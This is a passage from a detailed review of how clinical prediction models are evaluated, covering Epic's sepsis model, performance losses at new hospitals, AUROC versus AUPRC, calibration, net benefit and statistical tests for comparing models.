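The 0.87 does not measure prediction, because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. The Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is more informative, but reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of it. The simple regression did not use orders and still fell by 0.09, presumably because earlier predictions are harder and use less data. That leaves about 0.06 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall for reliance on orders to explain. The ranking of the two models also reversed, so ignoring treatment times would have led to choosing the wrong one for early warning.

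The scoring method may have caused the odd AUROC below 0.5. It used each stay's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while those without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. If scores for patients without sepsis counted until discharge, those patients had far more chances to reach a high value. This would lower the AUROC of both models, so it doesn't explain why their ranking reversed.

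Epic replied to this study that hospitals using the model had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The 44% apparently comes from a before-and-after study that Dutta and colleagues consider prone to bias. That study identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment didn't improve.

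### The second version

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

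| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC, version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before staff suspected sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version did better at all four sites, and its performance dropped very little when the researchers counted only predictions from before staff suspected sepsis. The improvement seems real, but its size is uncertain because the sites had adjusted only the second version to their own patients and were using its alerts during the test. An alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the sepsis definition. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which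 makes it less likely that the alerts had a large effect on how many patients met that definition.

The test also doesn't cover every patient. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

The differences between the sites probably come largely from case mix. Emory and MetroHealth had many easy cases, mostly emergency patients who went home within hours. Dutta and colleagues found a similar range inside one health system. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the second version's AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version performed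 worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from outside tests of the model's first version. These tests differed in method as well as hospital, so the range doesn't show that the model works in some hospitals and fails in others. The 0.47 is from Michigan and counts only predictions made before treatment, while the 0.83 is from a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes. At Michigan alone, the AUROC was 0.87, 0.62 or 0.47, depending on which predictions were counted.

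### One model at 23 unfamiliar hospitals

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, kept the outcome and the scoring the same and changed only the hospital. They used 50,106 stays from the 46 eICU hospitals with at least 500 stays each. They trained one logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict in-hospital death from the first 24 hours of data, then tested it on each of the other hospitals.

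Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, gave an AUROC of 0.854. At the held-out hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. Calibration varied too. One hospital had 56% of the predicted deaths, and another had 143%.

Small samples explain some of this. The paper doesn't give the number of deaths at each hospital, but if 9% of patients died, a hospital with 500 stays had 45 deaths. If the true AUROC were 0.85, the measured value would fall between about 0.78 and 0.92 in 95% of such samples, according to a standard formula. Among 23 hospitals, a value like 0.933 could therefore be mostly luck. The 0.688 is too low to be mostly luck unless that hospital had very few deaths. With only 15 deaths, the range would be about 0.73 to 0.97, and one result of 0.688 would be less surprising. Chance can't easily explain the calibration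 results either. With 45 expected deaths, the observed number should usually be between 70% and 130% of the prediction.

The rest of the range must come from case mix, differences in care and record-keeping, or faults in the model, and the study can't separate these causes.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of case mix from other reasons a model performs differently at another hospital. It measures how closely each outside patient resembles the patients a hospital wants to use the model for. Prediction errors were larger for patients who resembled them less. An ordinary external test can therefore make a model look unsuitable because the test includes patients the model was never meant for.

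### How much models usually lose

*Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies of machine-learning models for intensive care. Only 39 tested a model at a hospital that provided no training data. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at these hospitals (95% interval 0.017 to 0.064). It fell by more than 0.05 in 38.6% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9.1%.

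The largest loss was 0.32, for a model that predicts bloodstream infections, and the largest gain was 0.14, for a kidney model that went from 0.81 in China to 0.95 on MIMIC. Testing a model in another country doesn't improve it, so such a gain almost certainly means that the new patients were easier to classify. Easier patients may also have hidden a loss of accuracy in other models. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest also training a model on the new hospital's data alone, to show roughly what is achievable there.

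The average loss may overstate the effect of moving a model to a new hospital. When a study had tried several algorithms, the review recorded the one that scored best in internal testing. Some of these scored best by luck, and their scores would have dropped on any new patients. The average could instead understate the effect, because researchers may be more likely to publish external tests that went well. The evidence is also narrow, because 31 of the 39 studies used MIMIC or eICU.

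A small loss in AUROC can hide a serious failure. In a 2019 competition on predicting sepsis, the models' AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. But on the organisers' measure, which rewarded timely warnings, the models scored worse there than if they had made no predictions.

### Does the order of the models change?

A loss of performance on new groups of patients matters for comparing models mainly when some models lose more than others. Avati and colleagues checked this by training seven algorithms on one group of patients and testing them on others. The groups came from MIMIC-III and a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. The table gives the AUROC of four of the algorithms for predicting death in hospital. A Gaussian process bases its predictions on how similar a patient is to those in the training data.

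| Trained on | Tested on | Logistic regression | Gaussian process | Random forest | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston adults | Boston adults | 0.706 | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.784 |
| Boston adults | Boston newborns | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.394 |
| Boston adults | Children in Zhejiang | 0.459 | 0.685 | 0.567 | 0.381 |
| Adults up to 50 | Adults up to 50 | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
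| Adults up to 50 | Adults over 80 | 0.611 | 0.591 | 0.623 | 0.667 |

The recurrent network was the best of the seven on adults like those in its training data and nearly the worst on newborns and children. Avati and colleagues included these two groups as a stress test, and nobody would use an adult model on newborns. So few newborns die that a handful of cases may have determined the newborn results. The tests across age groups are more realistic. In them, the network went from nearly tying the random forest to leading it by 0.04, while the calibration error of most algorithms roughly doubled. Training on men and testing on women, or the reverse, hardly changed the scores.

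More recent studies have compared models across real hospitals. *TWICE* (2026) presents a generative model of intensive care stays and compares it with the strongest of several conventional models on 17 tasks. The two models performed about equally at the home hospitals (0.830 and 0.829) and showed no clear difference on MIMIC-IV (0.737 and 0.741). On eICU, the generative model led by 0.029 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.048). A paper that tested on only one of these outside datasets would have reported either a tie or a clear win, depending on which it used.

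The two versions of the Epic model ranked in the same order at all four health systems. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found differences between the departments of a single hospital. Fixed-rule sepsis scores performed worse in some departments than in others, while the performance of machine-learning models varied less. The machine-learning models had an advantage because they were built on that hospital's patients, so the gap between them and the scores might be smaller at other hospitals.

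A model that outperforms another by a large margin at one hospital therefore tends to stay ahead at others, but small leads often disappear, much as Pollet and McDermott found with two databases. But few studies test several models at more than two or three sites, so nobody yet knows how large a lead has to be to persist at a new hospital.

### Is local testing enough?

Some statisticians conclude that no model is ever valid in general. Van Calster, Steyerberg and others titled their 2023 paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (cited by Wong, Currey and colleagues). On this view, a hospital needs to test a model on its own patients even if the model did well elsewhere, and to repeat the test as patients and care change.

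With the second version of Epic's model, for example, a hospital in Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to find 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would find far fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. Before their silent test, Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the previous year at their own hospitals.

Rockenschaub and colleagues argue instead that a model should be judged across a range of hospitals, unless it is meant for use only where it was built. For a finished product, the two positions are compatible, because results from many hospitals help a buyer decide which products to test locally.

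Results from many hospitals can help researchers choose a method as well as rule out weak ones. Researchers can train each method afresh at every hospital and count how often one beats another. If boosted trees beat regression at 18 of 20 hospitals, they are a good choice for the next hospital, even if their AUROC ranges from 0.69 to 0.93 across hospitals.

Small hospitals have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. At the largest hospital in their test group, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann compared a model trained at other hospitals with one trained only on local patients. The local model's AUROC was 0.614 at first and 0.796 after 2,400 patients, still below the outside model's 0.849. A hospital with 45 recorded deaths can test a model locally, but the measured AUROC could be off by 0.07 in either direction, which is more than the gap between most competing models.

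## Choosing the performance measures

The ranking of two models on the same test patients can reverse when the measure changes, because each measure assesses a different aspect of performance. In the table, cases are patients with the outcome, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Measure | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Share of case/non-case pairs in the right order | Correct order anywhere in the ranking |
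| AUPRC | Average of the precision at each case's rank | Few false alarms among the highest risks |
| Observed/expected ratio | Number of cases / sum of predicted risks | A correct total (1 is ideal) |
| Brier score | Average of (predicted risk − outcome)², with outcome 0 or 1 | Good ranking and calibration together (lower is better) |
| Sensitivity at a fixed alarm rate | Cases among the top k% of patients / all cases | Finding many cases with limited staff |
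| Net benefit | (true alarms − w × false alarms) / all patients | Good decisions when a false alarm costs w times what a found case is worth |

### Why AUPRC can't be compared between cohorts

Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have the outcome and 10% of those who don't. Its precision is 67% if 20% of patients have the outcome but only 14% if 2% do, although the model is no worse at telling patients apart.

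The AUPRC changes in the same way. In the earlier example of six patients, the order from highest to lowest risk was died, lived, died, died, lived, lived. The precision at the three deaths is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which gives an AUPRC of 0.81. Now suppose the cohort has ten copies of each survivor, with the same predicted risks. The AUROC is still 0.78, but the precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the AUPRC falls to 0.47.

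Adjusting the AUPRC for the chance level doesn't solve the problem. The chance level is 0.50 in the first cohort and 0.09 in the second. Subtracting it from the AUPRC gives 0.31 and 0.37, and dividing the AUPRC by it gives 1.6 and 5.1, so the same model now looks better in the second cohort. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, found the same problem in simulations where 1%, 10% or 50% of the cases were positive. Each simulated model's AUROC stayed constant while its AUPRC changed drastically, and no simple correction removed the effect.

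Some studies still report the ratio to chance. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses it to show whether true cases are concentrated among the highest-ranked patients. The ratio is informative for a single diagnosis, but a higher ratio for a rarer diagnosis doesn't mean the model predicts it better.

### Does AUPRC suit rare outcomes better?

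The outcome's frequency is the same for every model evaluated on a single test set, so comparing their AUPRCs is legitimate. Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC is a better basis for comparison than AUROC when the outcome is rare. Richardson and colleagues trace the preference for AUPRC to a remark in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one outcome is much more common than the other.

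Medical researchers took up the idea. In *The precision-recall curve overcame the optimism*, Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) recommended AUPRC for rare diseases because its correlation with precision was 0.995, compared with 0.724 for AUROC. This is expected because AUPRC is an average of precisions.

In *Machine Learning Models for Prediction of Maternal Hemorrhage and Transfusion*, about 3% of the women had the outcome. Every method had an AUROC above 0.80, which many readers would consider adequate, but only about 13% of the best model's alarms were correct. According to the study, this is acceptable for a cheap and safe preventive measure, but not for a risky or expensive one.

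McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the rarity of the outcome is the wrong reason to choose AUPRC. They set the alarm threshold at each case's predicted risk in turn and average the results. If FPR is the share of non-cases above the threshold, the alarm rate is the share of all patients above it, and π is the outcome's frequency, then:

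AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / alarm rate)

The AUPRC gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking because it divides by the alarm rate, which is small there. Suppose ten patients are ranked by predicted risk, and the two cases are in second and ninth place. The AUROC is 0.50 and the AUPRC is 0.36. Moving either case up one place raises the AUROC to 0.56. The AUPRC rises to 0.61 if the upper case moves to first place, but only to 0.38 if the lower case moves to eighth.

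Correcting a ranking error among the highest-scoring patients is useful when a nurse can visit only one patient, but correcting one further down the ranking matters more when a screening programme is trying to miss nobody. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are a serious problem or when nobody knows yet how the model will be used. They found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better for rare outcomes. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

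Their analysis hasn't ended the dispute. A post on the blog Blopig accepts that choosing models by AUPRC can favour some groups of patients, but defends using it for evaluation. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* calls AUPRC essential. Its models predicted HER2, a protein that guides treatment, and about 21% of the slides were positive. Their AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 looked usable, but their AUPRCs were only 0.41 to 0.45, and at the default threshold they found 7% to 8% of the positive slides.

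That last failure is weaker evidence for AUPRC than it seems, because moving the threshold would change the sensitivity without changing either area. The most useful number in the haemorrhage study was the 13% precision, which it could report without AUPRC. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early oesophageal cancer, concludes that neither area shows the workload from false alarms. A hospital can learn more from the number of true and false alarms at the threshold it plans to use.

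### Checking the probabilities

Neither the AUROC nor the AUPRC measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low. In Shin and Kim's test on Stanford patients, the version of GLoC-EHR that reasons before answering predicted an average 57% risk of a long stay, but only 31% of stays were long. Its AUROC was still 0.76, and no model they tested on these patients had a higher one.

The observed/expected ratio here is 0.31/0.57, or 0.54. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration, because overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others. One form of this error can be detected with the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes with the log-odds of the predicted risk as the only input. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

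A calibration plot shows more because it plots the observed frequency against the predicted risk across the whole range. Some papers reduce it to the expected calibration error, the average size of the gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients. This error depends on how the researchers group the patients, and it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

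Van Calster and colleagues illustrate these checks with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91 and its calibration slope was 0.93, both good results. But there were 23% more cancers than it predicted, and the calibration plot showed that its risk estimates were too low across almost the whole range.

The Brier score covers ranking and calibration in one number, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome is. Giving every patient the average risk π produces a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 for an outcome that affects half the patients and 0.0099 for one that affects 1%. A model with a Brier score of 0.01 can therefore be useless. The scaled version, 1 − Brier score / [π(1 − π)], is 0 for a model that gives every patient the average risk and 1 for a perfect model.

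### Two alarms and 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two products whose only output is an alarm. It tests both on the same 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have the outcome.

| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 60 | 50 |
| False alarms | 200 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 62.5% |
| Precision | 23% | 36% |
| Accuracy (share of patients classified correctly) | 78% | 88% |
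| F1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Net benefit if a false alarm costs 1/9 of a found case | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Net benefit if a false alarm costs 1/19 of a found case | 0.049 | 0.045 |

If a false alarm offsets one ninth of a found case, A's net benefit is (60 − 200/9)/1,000 = 0.038 and B's is (50 − 90/9)/1,000 = 0.040. B's result is equivalent to finding 40 cases with no false alarms. If a false alarm offsets only one nineteenth of a found case, A has the higher net benefit. A finds ten more cases than B but raises 110 more false alarms, so their net benefits are equal when a false alarm offsets one eleventh of a found case.

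Accuracy and F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, are both higher for B, however bad a false alarm is. An alarm that never went off would have an accuracy of 92%, higher than either product's. Accuracy gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad in medicine.

The harm of a false alarm also determines the right threshold for a model that produces probabilities. Treating a patient with risk t is worthwhile if t times the benefit of treating a true case exceeds (1 − t) times the harm of treating someone unnecessarily. The two are equal when harm divided by benefit is t/(1 − t), so a ratio of one ninth gives a threshold of 10% and one nineteenth gives 5%. If A and B produced probabilities, the hospital would change their thresholds when this ratio changed, and the numbers of alarms would change too.

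Doctors rarely agree on exactly how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more case, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries settled on 5% to 40%. The plot also includes treating everyone and treating no one, because a model can beat its rival and still be no more useful than one of these options. If the 1,000 patients had included 100 cases instead of 80, with the same alarms from A and B, treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.053 at the 5% threshold, higher than either product.

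ADNEX passes this test, but by less than one might expect from its AUROC. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the more extensive operation. It would spare 296 women unnecessary surgery but miss 20 cancers, and at this threshold each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations.

If staffing limits a team to visiting 140 patients out of 1,000, the hospital should set both products to 140 alarms and compare how many cases each finds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that sensitivity, precision and net benefit all rank the models in the same order once the patients, the number of alarms and the costs are fixed. Fixing the sensitivity instead is harder to justify because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, requiring at least 90% sensitivity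 can imply very different risk thresholds in different populations.

### A model that leads on AUROC and trails on AUPRC

The ranking of real models can depend on the measure, as it does for GLoC-EHR, the language model that works from a compressed patient record. The table compares the version that Shin and Kim trained on three tasks at once with the strongest of the other models. LightGBM and XGBoost are both gradient-boosted tree models.

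| Model | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC | AUROC, death in hospital | AUPRC, death in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoC-EHR, three tasks at once | 0.873 | 0.524 | 0.955 | 0.430 |
| EHR-BERT, one task at a time | 0.871 | 0.538 | 0.961 | 0.456 |
| EHR-BERT, three tasks at once | 0.870 | 0.531 | 0.958 | 0.456 |
| LightGBM on code counts | 0.864 | 0.530 | 0.953 | 0.452 |
| XGBoost on code counts | 0.863 | 0.536 | 0.953 | 0.461 |

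This version of GLoC-EHR has a higher average AUROC than every baseline but a lower average AUPRC than six of them, including the four shown here. Most of the AUPRC gap between it and XGBoost comes from predicting death, where its AUROC is slightly higher than XGBoost's. XGBoost apparently has fewer false alarms among the patients it ranks at highest risk and makes more mistakes further down the ranking.

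Only about 3% of these patients died, some 214 people, so a few survivors ranked near the top for predicted risk can noticeably change the AUPRC. The two averages agree on the version of GLoC-EHR trained on one task at a time, which leads on both. But a paper about the three-task version could have claimed either first or seventh place among the same models, depending on which average it reported in the abstract.

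### What averages over patients hide

A model can score well over all patients even if it cannot tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients within any group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 intensive care patients, of whom 200 die, and 9,000 ward patients, of whom 90 die. A model assigns a 20% risk to every intensive care patient and a 1% risk to every ward patient. Its AUROC over all 10,000 patients is 0.80, and its calibration is perfect. Yet its AUROC within either group is 0.50, because every patient in the group has the same predicted risk.

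Calibration can fail within groups too. If a model gives every patient a 10% risk, but the outcome occurs in 5% of men and 15% of an equal number of women, the overall ratio of observed to expected cases is still 1. Calibration plots for each group would show this. AUROCs are harder to compare between groups because case mix affects them.

The choice of measure can also create differences in performance between groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, in which the outcome occurred in 5% of patients in one and 1% in the other. They repeatedly tried small random changes to the ranking and kept the version with the best overall score. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Choosing by AUPRC made it worse in the group with fewer cases and improved it in the group with more, because most of the highest-ranked patients came from that group.

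The evidence from real data is weaker. The same team trained boosted trees on four datasets, including MIMIC, and compared groups by sex and race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar outcome frequencies, but the bias towards the group with more cases was larger where the frequencies differed more. None of these differences in frequency was as large as the fivefold difference in the simulation.

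### Averaging scores or counting wins

Benchmarks with many tasks need some way to summarise them. Averaging the raw scores lets a large lead on one task outweigh small losses on others, while counting wins treats every lead as equal. The two can disagree even with three tasks:

| Task | GLoC-EHR, three tasks at once | EHR-BERT, one task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, AUROC | 0.955 | 0.961 |
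| Long stay, AUROC | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Readmission, AUROC | 0.798 | 0.782 |
| Average | 0.873 | 0.871 |
| Tasks won | 1 | 2 |

GLoC-EHR wins on average because of readmission alone, while both of EHR-BERT's wins are by about 0.006 or less.

Averages become especially unreliable when a measure has no lower limit. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, uses a version of AUPRC rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. Its random forest had a median score of 0.87 but scored −71.6 for one species. A few such values would dominate the mean, so the benchmark reports the median for this measure. However, the median hides the failures, which in medicine could be the tasks that matter most. Publishing the score for every task lets readers see both the typical performance and the failures.

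### What current guidance recommends

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for models that support medical decisions, and the guideline appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They recommend that every study report four things:

- the AUROC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of clinical usefulness
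- a plot of the predicted risks, separately for patients with and without the outcome

The guideline advises against 15 of the 32 measures, mostly because they are not "proper". A measure is proper if a model that gives the true probabilities gets the best expected score. Accuracy and F1 are improper at most clinically relevant thresholds. Correcting ADNEX's risk estimates, which were too low, improved the probabilities but lowered both accuracy and F1. F1 and AUPRC also leave out true negatives, the patients a model correctly classifies as not having the condition, which the guideline considers a serious flaw in medicine.

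Machine-learning practice is quite different. Flores and colleagues had a language model survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two general conferences, accuracy was the most common measure, used in more than half of the papers. At CHIL, which specialises in health, AUROC was the most common and AUPRC was also popular. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

Critics of these habits also disagree with one another. Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, covering only the part of the curve with few false alarms. Cabitza and colleagues call the ordinary AUROC misleading because it gives weight to thresholds no doctor would use, and they want either a local AUROC or the average net benefit over a relevant range. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUROC. They argue that the ordinary one has a clear meaning as a measure of ranking, and that net benefit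 already accounts for the harms of errors.

Researchers disagree about the Brier score for a similar reason. It amounts to averaging a model's losses over every possible weight for a false alarm, and in 2017 Assel and colleagues objected that many of these weights are clinically absurd. Flores and colleagues accept the objection but keep the score, averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. This is a reasonable compromise when doctors can agree on a range but not on a single threshold.

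AUROC and the ordinary Brier score, calculated on the same patients, are a sensible start for comparing methods with no particular use in mind. A hospital choosing a finished product should give more weight to calibration and to net benefit at its own thresholds. In both cases, the researchers should name the main measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever one ranks their own model first.

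## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

Two equally good models will almost never get exactly the same score on a set of test patients. A higher score is evidence of a better model only if the difference is larger than chance could easily produce.

### Counting cases instead of patients

Even a very large dataset may contain few cases of the outcome being predicted. *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) includes a task of predicting emergency admissions for diabetes within 30 days. The training and validation data contained 5,034,065 monthly predictions, but only 701 of these preceded such an admission. The test data came from a tenth of all patients, so it probably contained about 80 positive cases. A neural network had the higher AUROC (0.892 against 0.827), while logistic regression had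 three times the AUPRC (0.018 against 0.006). With so few cases, a handful of patients near the top of the ranking could account for the AUPRC result.

To see why the cases matter most, take each patient with the outcome and find the share of patients without it who have a lower predicted risk. The AUROC is the average of these shares. Millions of patients without the outcome make each share very precise, but the average still covers only 80 patients. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, give a formula for the variance of an AUROC. When the outcome is rare, it simplifies to

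variance ≈ A(1 − A) / (2 × cases) × [(1 − A)/(2 − A) + A/(1 + A)]

where A is the AUROC. The total number of patients has dropped out. The full formula gives these 95% intervals for a model with an AUROC of 0.80:

| Patients | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | ± 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 100 | ± 0.044 |
| 100,000 | 100 | ± 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | ± 0.014 |

A common rule of thumb is to validate a model on at least 100 cases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended that minimum, and ideally 200 or more, after testing six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted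 risks are spread.

They also show that a small test of calibration can be misleading. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 cases. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated frequency of the outcome ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

### Comparing two models on the same patients

When two models face the same patients, much of the chance in their scores is shared. An unusually difficult set of patients lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them largely unchanged. Accuracy is a poor measure for most clinical purposes, but it makes the effect easy to count by hand. Suppose two models classify 500 patients:

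| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 400 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 25 | 45 |

Model A is right for 430 patients (86%) and model B for 425 (85%), a gap of one percentage point. The models are both right or both wrong for 445 patients, so the gap comes entirely from the other 55, of whom A is right for 30 and B for 25. A fair coin tossed 55 times would often give a more uneven split.

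If d is the share of patients on whom the models disagree, g the gap and n the number of patients, the standard error of the gap is

√[(d − g²)/n] = √[(0.11 − 0.0001)/500] = 0.015

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.02 to 0.04. Calculating it from the two accuracies alone, as if they came from separate groups of patients, would give −0.03 to 0.05, which is 1.5 times as wide.

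At the same rate of disagreement, the interval's lower edge would reach zero with about 4,200 patients. That is still too few, because if the true gap is 0.01, the measured gap will fall below 0.01 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 8,600 patients, or about 3,100 if the models disagreed on 4% of patients instead of 11%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, which is one reason label noise makes good models hard to tell apart.

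### Intervals for a gap in AUROC

The same reasoning applies to AUROC, although the calculation takes more work. The variance of the difference between two models' AUROCs is the sum of their individual variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the two AUROCs rise and fall together from one set of test patients to another. Researchers usually estimate the variance of the difference with DeLong's method or a paired bootstrap.

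DeLong's method starts from the shares described above. For each patient who died, it takes the share of survivors ranked lower by model A and subtracts the same share for model B. For each survivor, it does the same with the share of deaths ranked higher. The variance of the gap is then

(variance of the differences among deaths / number of deaths) + (variance of the differences among survivors / number of survivors)

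When deaths are rare, the first term is usually much the larger.

The paired bootstrap imitates repeating the study with new patients. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, putting each one back, until it has a new set of the same size. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The computer scores both models on this set, records the difference in their scores and starts again. *pROC*, a widely used software package, does this 2,000 times by default. The middle 95% of the recorded differences can serve as a 95% confidence interval. Both models must be scored on the same redrawn patients, or the benefit of pairing is lost. If patients have several predictions each, as in the diabetes task, the computer should draw whole patients rather than single predictions, because one person's monthly predictions are not independent.

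In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked how often this simple "percentile" interval and several alternatives contained the true score in 24 imaging tasks. The percentile interval was reliable in a very wide range of settings, while a variant called the basic bootstrap was usually the worst. A reliable interval can still be wide. In a typical classification task, 1,000 images were not enough to get an AUROC interval as narrow as 0.05.

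The number of patients needed to compare two AUROCs depends heavily on how similar the models are. Grolleau and colleagues compared a machine-learning model with an older clinical score for predicting death in intensive care. The two had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80 on MIMIC-IV patients. If a fifth of patients die, they estimate that a study would need 590 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. When they guessed at the distribution of predicted risks instead of using the MIMIC-IV data, they estimated that 770 patients were needed, even though the difference was larger, at 0.03.

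By the variance formula, the figure of 590 is plausible only if the two AUROCs have a correlation of roughly 0.9 or more across test sets. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 5,700 patients. A team comparing a neural network with a points chart should therefore not rely on the figure of 590.

DeLong's method can also mislead when one model is the other with an extra input, such as a new blood test. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* warns of serious problems with comparing the AUROCs of such models and recommends testing the new input within the regression itself. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* allows the comparison provided both models are already fixed and the test patients are independent of the training patients. A paper that fits and tests both models on the same patients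 doesn't meet these conditions.

### An audit of 347 imaging papers

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025), Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues estimated how often a model's published lead over other models could be due to chance. They examined all 347 eligible papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. The papers covered classification, which assigns an image to a category such as a diagnosis, and segmentation, which outlines an organ or tumour. Most segmentation papers use the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1.

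More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others, usually with the best score in bold type.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 126 | 221 |
| Tested for statistical significance | 13% | 10% |
| Median lead over the second-best method | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with enough detail to estimate the probability of a false claim | 43 | 131 |
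| Estimated probability above 5% | 86% of these | 53% of these |
| Estimated probability above 30% | 58% of these | 25% of these |

A claim is "false" here if the second-best method is actually at least as good as the winner. For classification, the Bayesian calculation starts by assuming that all possible rates of agreement and disagreement between the two methods are equally plausible. It then updates this assumption with the test results, draws many possible pairs of true accuracies and counts how often the second method equals or beats the first. For the 500 patients above, with their split of 30 to 25, the probability of a false claim is about 25%. This probability can't exceed 50%, because the winner scored higher. For segmentation, the calculation uses the average difference in Dice score, how much the scores vary between images and how closely the two methods' scores correlate.

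With this neutral starting point, the result is almost the same as the p-value of a one-sided significance test, so the 5% limit is slightly more lenient than the usual two-sided test. Readers can do the calculation with an online tool. *How does it work?*, the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) guide to the tool, says that the appropriate limit depends on the context.

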